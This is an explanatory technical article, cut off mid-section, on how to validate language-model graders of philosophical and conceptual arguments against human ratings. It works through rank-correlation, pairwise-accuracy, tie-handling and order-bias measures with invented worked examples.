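# Validating language-model graders of open-ended arguments against human judgments

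## What a grader of arguments does and what it is checked against

A language-model grader receives a text that argues for something (the position) and an argument against that text (the critique), and it returns a score, a ranking or a preference. The research literature often calls such a model a "judge". To validate a grader, researchers compare its output with people's judgments of the same arguments. Human judgment usually serves as the reference because philosophy, decision theory (the study of rational choice) and strategy for advanced AI have no answer key, unlike mathematics or programming, where researchers could check the answers directly.

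*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example of a position that claims to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", the supposed barrier that keeps purely factual premises from yielding a moral conclusion. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look factual, since the first is about what a person believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

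One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports a belief, and the report could be true even if Bertie had no obligation. Another critique objects that the second premise, "all her beliefs are true", makes a moral claim, because the conclusion follows only if that premise includes the claim that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Three experts scored both critiques from 0 to 1. They gave the first overall scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, and the second 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

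Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the failing critique 0.9. In its step-by-step reasoning, it called the premise grammatically descriptive and then treated the moral content of Dahlia's belief as a smuggled moral premise. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on their collection and call it fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion after very little thought. Both critiques conclude that the argument does not bridge the gap, so a grader can tell them apart only by the reasons they give.

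In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), for example, the grader's prompt contains the position, the critique, a condensed rubric (a written scoring guide), and an instruction to think step by step and return seven scores in a fixed format. The researchers then measure how far those scores are from the reference scores, which a human rater gave to the same critiques.

### Questions without an answer key

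Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual when nobody has realistic access to the true answer, or to a widely accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Questions about ethics and the nature of consciousness are the standard examples. Whether a fast algorithm for factoring numbers exists is not a conceptual question, because a proof would settle it. Whether a given chemical causes cancer isn't either. Many fields include both kinds of question. In voting theory, for example, one can prove that a set of axioms is inconsistent, but not that a formal definition of fairness captures what people mean by the word.

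Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that much of the work to reduce risks from advanced AI is also conceptual. They add that current training depends on plentiful data and reliable feedback, so models tend to do worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or proof.

Grading arguments is meant to help when a question has no answer key. The 2025 paper rests on the thesis that people can judge an argument more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can judge the conclusion it bears on, especially when the context is fixed. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob might object with trolley cases, where intuitions about an action seem to depend on more than its consequences, or he might argue that the theory has problems when the amounts of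 good are infinite. Readers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection is more central, that the infinity objection is harder to dispute, and that it would lose nearly all its relevance if Alice limited her claim to finite cases.

Cooper and colleagues concede that this thesis is hard to justify in theory. They point instead to philosophy, where few large debates have been settled but both sides consider many of the same arguments important, which is why textbooks teach the arguments. They also report that, on one critique, raters with opposite views of the conclusion came to agree closely about the critique's strength after discussion. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is thin because it comes from a single critique.

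This separation is not always complete, though. A position may rest openly on a contested view, such as that one ought to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has filled the boxes according to its forecast of the chooser's decision. If a critique simply denies that view, the rater has to take a side on the conclusion. The same raters found that this caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations of a text.

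### What "good argument" can mean

Researchers have asked raters to judge quite different things under the name of quality. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, sorted the existing theories into a scheme that most later work adopts. It has three main dimensions:

- **Logical quality, or cogency.** The premises are rationally worthy of belief, they are relevant to the conclusion, and together they suffice to draw it. This is a looser standard than soundness, which requires true premises and a deductively valid inference.
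- **Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness.** The argumentation persuades its target audience. The author's credibility, emotional appeal, style and arrangement all contribute.
- **Dialectical quality, or reasonableness.** The argumentation helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, and it rebuts the counterarguments that one could anticipate.

Their example is an argument against the death penalty: everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and execution violates it. The logic seems sound and the wording is clear. But a reader shaken by a particular murder case may reject the premise, and another may accept it but doubt that it is the most relevant point in the debate.

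Persuasiveness belongs to the rhetorical dimension, and people have long confused it with the other two dimensions. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman and his co-author asked whether a strong argument is one that gains the audience's adherence or one that "ought to gain it". They also distinguished persuasive argumentation, which aims at a particular audience, from convincing argumentation, which aims at all reasonable beings.

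The difference between an argument's strength and its persuasiveness shows in conceptual arguments. Under the rubric for the Dahlia critiques, appeals to authority add nothing to an argument's strength. A critique of dualism (the view that mind is distinct from matter) that only reports that most philosophers reject it scores zero for strength, even if it would persuade many readers. The difference can be harder to see in everyday arguments. Three experts scored 304 arguments from debate websites for Wachsmuth and colleagues, and overall quality correlated at 0.84 with cogency, 0.81 with effectiveness and 0.86 with reasonableness, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Cogency and effectiveness correlated with each other at 0.81. Some of that correlation may come from the procedure, since each expert scored every dimension of a text and a general impression could have influenced all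 the scores.

The labels in existing collections do not always show which dimension the raters had in mind. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users mark replies that changed their opinion. Researchers have used those marks to study persuasion, but Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus (2024) observe in *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* that one can equally read them as signs of acceptability, a dialectical property. Other collections record whether annotators would recommend an argument for use in a speech, which the same survey classifies under relevance.

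Research on argument quality pays less attention to strict logic than a newcomer might expect. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 collections, found particular interest in rhetorical effectiveness, probably in part because online forums supply ready-made ratings of persuasion. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) trace how the field came to focus on dialectical considerations at the expense of validity and soundness. A grader that agrees well with people on such material may still make the mistake that Opus 4 made about Aunt Dahlia.

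### Scores, rankings and choices

Human judgments of arguments come in three forms. A rater can score each argument, rank a set of arguments, or choose the better of two, sometimes with the option of a tie.

Scores carry the most information, provided that raters use the scale in the same way. Raters often do not use the whole scale. In a pilot with a four-point scale, Wachsmuth and colleagues found that annotators rarely chose the lowest or highest score, so the researchers switched to three points to force clearer decisions. A ranking keeps the order of the scores but not the distances between them. If three critiques score 0.95, 0.45 and 0.43, the ranking does not show that the last two are nearly equal. A ranking can be derived from scores, and pairwise choices from a ranking, but the reverse requires further assumptions. Raw pairwise choices may not even fit a ranking, since people may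 prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Choosing between two arguments is easier than scoring them and yields more consistent data, according to the literature reviewed in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026). The drawback is the number of comparisons, since *n* arguments make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The collection used in the study has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. If the topics were of equal size, comparing every pair within each topic would take roughly 40,000 judgments for each quality dimension. The collection's creators sampled 13,952 comparisons instead.

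To turn a sample of choices into scores, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each argument *i* a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers *i* to *j* at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

So an argument of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose raters prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, and never compare A with C. The fitted strengths of A, B and C are in the ratio 9:3:1, so the model predicts that A would beat C nine times out of ten. The model can handle contradictory choices because it treats every choice as probabilistic.

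Ties need an extra rule. Ocampo and colleagues count each tie as two comparisons, one won by each side. Other researchers extend the formula.

Multiplying every strength by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model determines only their ratios. It can rank an argument above its rivals, but it doesn't show whether the whole group is good or bad. If nobody compared arguments across topics, strengths from different topics are not on a common scale.

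### Four uses of the grades

How much a grader's errors matter depends on what people do with its grades.

Researchers sometimes compare models to see whose ratings come closest to the experts'. For the successor to the collection with the Dahlia example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average expert rating. Such comparisons should test the models under similar conditions. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, most responses from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached the length limit before the model finished reasoning, so the researchers reran the Qwen models with a limit four times as high, on a smaller subset.

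In other cases, models write the arguments and a grader's scores are used to rank the models. Cooper and colleagues describe a version in which one model adds a new critique to a position that already has three rated critiques, and a second model grades the new one using the rated three as examples. The ranking depends on each model's average score, so a grader that scores every model 0.2 too high does no harm, and random errors largely cancel over many arguments. But a tendency to overrate one model's prose biases the comparison.

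A grader can be used to pick the best of several arguments, such as ten candidate critiques of one essay. It then has to rank the best one first, but the order of the bad ones hardly matters, nor does how high or low the scores are overall. Search engines for arguments also need the best results at the top, but they show users a list, so more of the order matters.

**Applying a threshold.** The level of a grader's scores matters to a moderator screening out poor contributions, or to a researcher testing whether a model can produce a very strong critique at all. For these uses, as Cooper and colleagues put it, a grader's 0.9 should correspond to roughly an expert's 0.9. Scoring every argument too high by the same amount is harmless when comparing models, but it lets bad arguments pass a threshold. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth,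 Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes work on maximal quality, meaning what an argument ideally achieves, from work on minimal quality, such as freedom from fallacies or an acceptable tone. Many thresholds concern minimal quality, and a grader that sorts excellent arguments from good ones may have had little testing on it.

**Supplying a training signal.** Developers can also adjust a model, or its prompt, so that its arguments earn higher grades. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, a forum post, reports that graders greatly sped up work on prompts for writing better critiques. This use demands the most of a grader, because selecting for high grades also selects arguments that the grader overrates. When the 2025 collection's creators picked out machine-written critiques that their best graders had rated highly, some of them did not deserve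 the rating. Training repeats that selection many times, and it can produce arguments unlike any on which researchers validated the grader.

### Agreement and validity

Agreement means that a grader's output matches human judgments, while validity means that the output reflects the quality the grader is supposed to measure. Researchers can observe agreement directly but have to argue for validity, and a grader can have either one without the other.

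Human judges may agree with each other but be judging the wrong quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues argue that in an earlier dataset, where crowdworkers compared arguments for convincingness, the labels actually reflect rhetorical effectiveness. They are also wary of treating an argument's prominence in online debates as a measure of quality, since popularity often doesn't match merit. A grader could match such data perfectly and still be no help in identifying sound arguments.

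A grader can also agree with good human judgments for bad reasons. In Cooper and colleagues' collection, the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and model-written ones are disproportionately weak. A grader could therefore agree with the human judgments fairly often by recognising the author's style, without understanding the argument.

It may also matter whose judgments a grader is checked against. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* holds that several valid assessments of one argument may coexist, with no single true score. But the review found no information on the annotators' attributes for 45 of its 103 collections, and only five collections had annotators chosen for a balance of social or other characteristics.

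Expert ratings can also depend on the rater's intuitions. One critique in the 2025 collection is directed at the view that only interference by others can make a person unfree. It compares someone born without legs to someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and relies on the reader finding it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Four experts rated the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their intuitions influenced ratings of this kind and that other raters might have given different scores.

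Even unanimous scores should be interpreted carefully. The experts agreed almost perfectly on both critiques of the Dahlia argument. The low score for the first is secure because any careful reader can check the mistake, which is to confuse a report of a belief with an endorsement of it, whatever they think about "is" and "ought". The high score for the second is less secure because philosophers have seriously defended arguments of this form as counterexamples to the is-ought gap, and they still disagree about whether a premise like "all her beliefs are true" counts as moral.

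## Measures for ranked arguments: pairwise accuracy and rank correlation

The least demanding check of a grader is whether it ranks better arguments above worse ones. Measures of order ignore how high or low the grader's scores are, so they don't help with score thresholds. Different measures also penalize misplaced arguments by different amounts, so the choice of measure can change which grader performs best.

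In the following invented example, a human and three graders score five critiques of one position.

| Critique | Human | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Grader 1 ranks the critiques in the same order as the human, although it gives the worthless critique E a score of 0.65. Grader 2 matches the human on A, B and D but swaps the scores of C and E. Grader 3 swaps the scores of A and B.

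### Pairwise accuracy and Kendall's tau

Five critiques make ten pairs. Statisticians call a pair concordant if the two sets of scores put its members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Let *c* be the number of concordant pairs, *d* the number of discordant pairs, and *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 the number of all pairs among *n* arguments. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad \tau_a = \frac{c-d}{N}.$$

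Grader 1 has an accuracy of 1.0 and a tau of 1.0. Grader 2 reverses three pairs (C–D, C–E and D–E), so its accuracy is 0.7 and its tau is 0.4. Grader 3 reverses only A–B, for an accuracy of 0.9 and a tau of 0.8.

In *A new measure of rank correlation*, Kendall (1938) proposed tau, a coefficient he presented as easy to calculate and natural to interpret. Tau is the probability that a randomly chosen pair is concordant minus the probability that it is discordant. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric*, Gustav Fechner and others had discussed the idea around 1900, and Kendall rediscovered it independently.

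If neither side has ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so *d* = *N* − *c* and

$$\tau = \frac{2c - N}{N} = 2\cdot\text{accuracy} - 1, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}.$$

The two measures therefore carry the same information. Cooper and colleagues make this point about their pairwise ranking error, which is one minus the accuracy, and cite William Kruskal's 1958 survey *Ordinal measures of association* for it. The scales differ, though, since random guessing gives a tau of 0 and an accuracy of 0.5 on average. A reader may therefore find Grader 2's tau of 0.4 weak but its equivalent accuracy of 0.7 respectable.

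Kendall also gave the distribution of tau when one ranking is compared with all possible rankings. Of the 120 possible orders of five critiques, 29 have a tau of at least 0.4 and five have a tau of at least 0.8. A random order therefore does at least as well as Grader 2 in 24% of cases and at least as well as Grader 3 in 4%. With three critiques, a random order is perfect one time in six. A single position provides very little evidence about a grader, so researchers have to average over many positions.

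Cooper and colleagues compare only critiques of the same position. They average over the pairs within each position and then over positions, so the single pair from a two-critique position counts as much as all ten pairs in the example. Their ranking of graders used 856 pairs from 255 positions, an average of about 3.4 per position.

### Spearman's rho

The other common rank correlation is Spearman's rho. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Spearman rho metric* traces it to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman, *The proof and measurement of association between two things*. To compute it, one replaces each score by its rank and takes the linear correlation of the two sets of ranks. If critique *i* has rank $R_i$ in the human's order and $S_i$ in the grader's, and there are no ties, this reduces to

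$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - S_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Grader 2 puts C two places too low and E two places too high. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Grader 3 misplaces A and B by one place each, so its rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Rho can also be written as a count over pairs, which makes it easier to compare with tau. The sum of squared rank differences is always twice the sum, over the reversed pairs, of how many places apart the human put their members. It follows that

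$$\tau = 1 - 2\,\frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{\text{number of all pairs}}, \qquad \rho = 1 - 2\,\frac{\text{places between reversed pairs}}{\text{places between all pairs}}.$$

In the example, the number of places between the two arguments in a pair, summed over all ten pairs, is 20. Grader 2's three reversed pairs account for 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 of those places, and 1 − (2 × 4)/20 is again 0.6.

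So reversing two arguments lowers rho more if they are far apart in the ranking. But rank distance is a poor measure of the difference in quality. C and E are two places apart, and their human scores differ by 0.10, while A and B are one place apart, and their scores differ by 0.40. Swapping C and E still lowers rho more than swapping A and B.

Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves both tau and rho unchanged, so Grader 1 gets a perfect result on both, however generous its scores are.

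### Weighting a reversal by the human gap

The weighted pairwise ranking error of Cooper and colleagues uses the human scores as well as the human order. For one position with human scores *h*,

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{h_i > h_j} (h_i - h_j)\,\ell_{ij},$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is 0 if the grader also scores *i* above *j*, 1 if it scores *j* above *i*, and ½ if it scores them equally. The final figure is the average of *E* over positions. In their own illustration a human scores two critiques 0.45 and 0.43. A grader loses 0.02 for reversing them and 0.01 for tying them.

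In the five-critique example, Grader 2's three reversals have penalties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. Their sum, 0.20, divided by the ten pairs gives an error of 0.02. Grader 3 makes only one reversal, but its penalty is 0.40, which gives an error of 0.04.

| Measure | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
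| Weighted pairwise ranking error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Graders 2 and 3 swap ranks under the weighted error because Grader 2 makes more mistakes, but only among critiques that the human considered nearly worthless. Someone using Grader 2 to find the best critique would choose A, which the human scored 0.90. With Grader 3, they would choose B, which the human scored 0.50. For this use, only the weighted error ranks the two graders correctly.

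It is still only a proxy for that use. A grader that swapped B and C would also have a weighted error of 0.04, because their human scores differ by 0.40, but it would pick A correctly. If only the winner matters, researchers can report the human score of the critique the grader ranks first.

The difference is larger in collections with many weak critiques. Suppose a position has one excellent critique and nine that the human scored just above zero. Only nine of the 45 pairs involve the excellent one. A grader that puts it last but orders the other nine correctly has an accuracy of 0.8, while a grader that puts it first and orders the rest at random averages 0.6. Their weighted errors are about 0.2 and about 0, which more sensibly favours the second grader. Cooper and colleagues warn of a related problem, that adding easily recognised weak critiques makes most losses less informative. The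 weighted error is still partly affected, because the added pairs increase *N*. The worst possible error is close to 1 with one excellent and one worthless critique, but 0.2 with one excellent and nine worthless ones, so the position has less influence on the average.

Research on machine translation gives some evidence that unweighted counts mislead in practice. Researchers in that field have compared automatic graders with human ones for more than a decade. The source sentence corresponds to the position, and the competing translations to the critiques. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) built artificial graders that each detected one type of translation error perfectly and nothing else. Under a version of pairwise accuracy, a grader's result correlated more strongly with the number of errors of its type (a rank correlation of 0.66) than with how heavily the human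 raters had penalised each one (0.30). Under Dilanni and Deutsch's own measure, which takes the size of gaps into account, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.74.

They also looked at a grader that saw only the translation and not the source sentence, so it could judge fluency but hardly accuracy. It ranked sixth of 26 under pairwise accuracy and sixteenth under the gap-based measure. A similar control for arguments would use a grader that reads the critiques without the position. If it does well, graders can score well on the measure without understanding the objection.

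Dilanni and Deutsch's measure is the linear correlation between the human's gaps and the grader's gaps, over all pairs of translations of the same sentence. Unlike the weighted error, it also depends on the size of the grader's gaps. It was robust to random noise added to the scores, but a single extreme score could distort it. Their translation scores went as low as −100, and a scale from 0 to 1 limits that risk.

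Cooper and colleagues give two reasons for using the human gap as a weight: mistakes about nearly equal critiques matter less, and it is less certain that they are mistakes. The second reason is weaker near the ends of the scale. When their raters discussed disagreements over a critique's strength, they sometimes found no concrete reason for differences of up to 0.3 in the middle range, but differences such as 0.01 against 0.1 usually had an identifiable cause. Yet the weighted error penalizes a reversal across a vague gap of 0.25 far more than one across a well-founded gap of 0.09. So Grader 2's three reversals may well be real errors, even if they are unimportant.

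### Weighted errors from different collections

The scale of the weighted error depends on the gaps between the human scores. A grader that guesses at random reverses each pair half the time, so its expected error is half the mean gap. In the example, the ten gaps add up to 4.50, so the mean gap is 0.45 and the expected error from guessing is 0.225. The worst possible grader, which reverses every pair, has an error of 0.45.

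If the human had used only the lower half of the scale and halved every score, all these numbers would also halve. Grader 3's error would fall from 0.04 to 0.02 without any change in its grades. An error from one collection therefore cannot be compared with an error from another. On the collection of Cooper and colleagues, random guessing has an average loss of 0.173, which implies a mean gap of about 0.35. An error of 0.08 is 46% of the average loss from random guessing on that collection, but 36% in the example. The published errors also cannot be compared with the figures that Epoch AI charts for the successor collection, because those are linear correlations.

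Dividing the error by the mean human gap gives the share of the total gap that the grader reversed, which is 4% for Grader 2, 9% for Grader 3 and 50% for guessing. With many positions, it is better to divide the average error by the average gap than to divide position by position and then average. Otherwise, a position whose only two critiques have scores of 0.45 and 0.43 would contribute either 0% or 100% and count as much as a position with a wide gap, although the measure is meant to give small gaps less weight. Even after the division, a collection where most gaps are wide will be easier than one where most are narrow, so researchers who want to compare graders should run them on the same arguments.

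### When the grader gives equal scores

Language models often use only a few score levels. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that GPT-4, prompted for quality scores, gave both English–German translations the same score in 70% of pairs, while a grader trained to predict a continuous score did so in 0.7%. A grader's result can therefore depend more on how the measure handles ties than on anything else about the grader.

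Add a Grader 4 to the example, which gives the five critiques 0.90, 0.50, 0, 0 and 0. It gets seven pairs right and ties the three pairs among C, D and E. The human has no ties. Its result depends on the rule:

| Rule for the grader's ties | Value for Grader 4 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, a tie counts as an error | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, a tie earns half credit | 0.85 |
| Accuracy, tied pairs left out | 1.00 |
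| Tau-a | 0.70 |
| Tau-b | 0.84 |

A grader that broke its ties by tossing a coin would get half credit for them on average. Half credit also preserves the relation with tau, since (1 + 0.70)/2 = 0.85. Applying the same rule to the weighted error gives Grader 4 an error of 0.01, half that of Grader 2. This seems right, because tying three nearly worthless critiques is better than ordering them backwards.

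Leaving out tied pairs is the most dangerous rule, because it makes Grader 4 look as good as Grader 1 and a grader could raise its accuracy by calling uncertain pairs ties. Counting every tie as an error has the opposite fault, since a grader could raise its score by guessing at random instead of declaring ties. Deutsch and colleagues show that MaTESe, a translation grader that often ties, would have gone from −0.46 to about 0.15 under one such version of tau if it had broken its ties at random.

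Tau-b is a compromise that Kendall added in 1945. Let $t_g$ be the number of pairs that only the grader ties, and $t_h$ the number that only the human ties. Then

$$\tau_b = \frac{c-d}{\sqrt{(c+d+t_h)(c+d+t_g)}}.$$

Tau-a cannot reach 1 if there are ties, even when the grader reproduces the human scores exactly. Tau-b can, because pairs tied in both sets of scores drop out of its denominator. Tau-b also works fairly well on coarse scales. In *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, Agresti (1976) used various grids to divide a bivariate normal distribution into categories and compared how stable the measures were. Tau-b was usually more stable than the alternatives, including Goodman and Kruskal's gamma (a version of tau that leaves out ties) and three adaptations of rho.

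Tau-b is undefined if the grader gives every critique of a position the same score, since the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In practice, researchers then drop the position from the average. Deutsch and colleagues found that this could be exploited. When they rounded one grader's scores into a few levels, its average tau-b rose sharply, because close calls turned into ties and the hard sentences dropped out of the average. The effect also distorted an actual competition, in which MaTESe ranked above Metric-X although its average covered only 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher, 0.296 to 0.281.

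Argument collections are more vulnerable to this problem than the translation data, which had about 15 translations per sentence. For a position with two critiques, tau-b is 1, −1 or, if the grader ties them, undefined. A grader that ties the critiques whenever the choice is hard is therefore scored only on its easy positions. Giving ties half credit guards against this, as does reporting how many positions entered the average.

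### When the human gives equal scores

Human raters also give tied scores, especially on short scales. In the English–German data, 53% of the pairs had equal human scores, mostly because both translations were free of errors. Cooper and colleagues leave such pairs out of their unweighted error, and a gap of zero adds nothing to their weighted error, so neither error falls when a grader recognises that two arguments are equally good.

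Deutsch and colleagues propose to give credit for it. Writing $t_{hg}$ for the number of pairs tied on both sides, they define

$$\text{acc}_{eq} = \frac{c + t_{hg}}{c+d+t_h+t_g+t_{hg}},$$

the share of all pairs that the grader either orders correctly or correctly ties. This measure always has a value, so no position drops out.

Used alone, this measure would be unfair to graders with fine-grained scores, which almost never produce an exact tie. The proposal therefore includes tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold ε. It tries every candidate value of ε and keeps the one that gives the grader its highest accuracy.

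Suppose the human in the example had scored C, D and E all 0. The results would be:

| Measure | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Grader 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, human ties left out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Tau-b | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy with credit for ties | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| The same after tie calibration | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Grader 2 recovers fully, because any threshold between 0.10 and 0.40 ties its three lowest scores and nothing else. Grader 1 reaches at most 0.90, with a threshold just above 0.05, even though it puts no pair in the wrong order. Its gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and E are all 0.10, so no single threshold ties the worthless critiques without also tying good ones. Tie calibration therefore makes the measure depend on the spacing of the grader's scores as well as their order. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge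 that this assumes a given difference in score represents the same difference in quality everywhere on the scale.

In their data, the choice of rule had a large effect on how graders ranked. Of 18 graders, the one based on GPT-4 came first under tau-b, sixth under calibrated accuracy, and fifteenth under the version of tau that counts ties as errors.

Calibrated accuracy also needs a baseline. On the English–German data, a grader that calls every pair a tie scores 0.534 because it gets all the human ties right, while the best grader scored 0.605. Comparing either figure with 0.5, the usual result of guessing, would be very misleading. Deutsch and colleagues suggest reporting performance on tied and untied pairs separately to show where the accuracy comes from. One of the stronger graders was much better at identifying ties than at ordering untied pairs.

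A threshold ε chosen on one dataset doesn't always carry over to another. The best ε changed little between two years of English–German data, and using the other year's value altered the accuracy by about 2%. The Chinese–English thresholds did not transfer, probably because 23% of pairs had tied human scores in one year and 41% in the other. Deutsch and colleagues still defend choosing ε on the test data, since every grader gets the same advantage.

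*How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) applies tie calibration outside translation because human ratings on short ordered scales often tie. The same reasoning covers arguments rated on three or four levels. It is less persuasive for critiques scored in hundredths, where scores of 0.43 and 0.45 might both mean "equal" and an exact tie is partly an accident of rounding. For those critiques, leaving out pairs that humans tied and giving the grader half credit for pairs it tied is simpler and loses little.

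### When the grader chooses between two arguments

A grader can also read two arguments together and name the better one. Pairwise accuracy applies directly to these choices, but they have two problems that scoring each argument separately avoids. The grader's choice may depend on which argument comes first, and its choices across pairs may not fit any ranking.

A grader that always prefers the argument it reads first has an accuracy of 1.0 if the test lists the better argument first in every pair, but exactly 0.5 if each pair appears in both orders. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of moral arguments, uses one prompt for each ordered pair, so a set of five arguments would take 20 prompts instead of ten. Researchers can then count a pair as a tie, with half credit, if the grader's choice changes with the order.

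Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal a preference for the first argument, since that preference would recur every time. Ocampo and colleagues ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. The label differed between runs in at most 7.75% of cases. This suggests that random variation was small, but the smaller models they tested were both more stable and less accurate than the larger ones.

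How often a grader changes its mind matters less than where. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) derives this from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns choices into strengths. Under the model, the logarithm of the odds that *i* beats *j* equals the difference between the logarithms of their strengths:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \log\gamma_i - \log\gamma_j.$$

When two arguments are nearly equal in strength, either verdict is about as likely, so a changed verdict is ordinary noise that averages out. When one argument is much stronger, one verdict is much more likely than the other, and a changed verdict is strong evidence of error. Such errors tend to push an argument's estimated strength in one direction, which makes the ranking worse for the same number of comparisons. The usual rate of changed verdicts counts both kinds of change equally.

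Suppose one grader of the five critiques follows the order of presentation on C–D, C–E and D–E and is right on every other pair. Another follows it on A–C, A–D and A–E and is right on the rest. Both change their verdict on 30% of pairs when the order is reversed and have an accuracy of 0.85 with half credit, but the first has a weighted error of 0.01 and the second has one of 0.13.

The remaining problem is a cycle, in which the grader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores given one at a time cannot produce cycles of preference, although a tie threshold can produce something similar: with ε slightly above 1, scores of 1 and 2 are tied, and so are 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 are not. Cycles are easy to count if the grader has compared every pair without ties. In any three arguments that don't form a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. So if argument *i* wins $w_i$ of its comparisons,

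$$\text{number of cycles of three} = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}.$$

A grader might order nine of the ten pairs correctly but prefer E to A. The wins of A to E are then 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and the formula gives 10 − 7 = 3 cycles. The grader's choices have an accuracy of 0.9. Their weighted error is 0.09, because the one mistake is on the pair with the widest gap. Ranking by number of wins, which gives the same order as the Bradley-Terry model here, puts A back above E but ties A with B and D with E. With half credit for ties, the ranking's accuracy is still 0.9, but its weighted error falls to about 0.02. The other comparisons outweigh the mistake in the ranking, so results for the choices and results for the ranking built from them are not interchangeable.

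Combining choices this way corrects only isolated mistakes. If the grader wrongly prefers E to all four other arguments because of its style, E comes first. There are then no cycles, asking in both orders changes nothing, and the weighted error is 0.155.

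## Measures for scored arguments: correlation, error and chance-corrected agreement

Grader 1 is perfect by measures of order, even though it gives the worthless critique E a score of 0.65. Several other measures use the scores themselves, and they differ mainly in which of a grader's faults they fail to detect.

In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the human's score for critique *i* and $g_i$ is the grader's. The means are $\bar h$ and $\bar g$, and the standard deviations $s_h$ and $s_g$ measure how widely each set of scores spreads around its mean. The covariance $s_{hg}$ is the average of $(h_i-\bar h)(g_i-\bar g)$ and is positive if the grader tends to give high scores where the human does.

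### Linear correlation

Pearson's *r* divides the covariance by both standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{s_{hg}}{s_h\, s_g}.$$

Pearson's *r* equals 1 when two sets of scores plotted against each other lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope and height. In the five-critique example, the human's scores have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.34, while Grader 1's have a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.11. Neither difference affects *r*, which is 0.977 for Grader 1, 0.983 for Grader 2 and 0.730 for Grader 3.

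Like the weighted pairwise ranking error, *r* penalises Grader 3's single reversal of A and B more than Grader 2's three reversals among nearly worthless critiques. But *r* is also slightly higher for Grader 2 than for Grader 1, even though Grader 1 orders every argument correctly. Grader 1's *r* falls a little below 1 because its scores are spaced differently from the human's. The human put A 0.40 above B and C 0.05 above D, while Grader 1's gaps are 0.10 and 0.05.

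### Absolute and squared error

The most direct measures are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert g_i-h_i\rvert, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i-h_i)^2.$$

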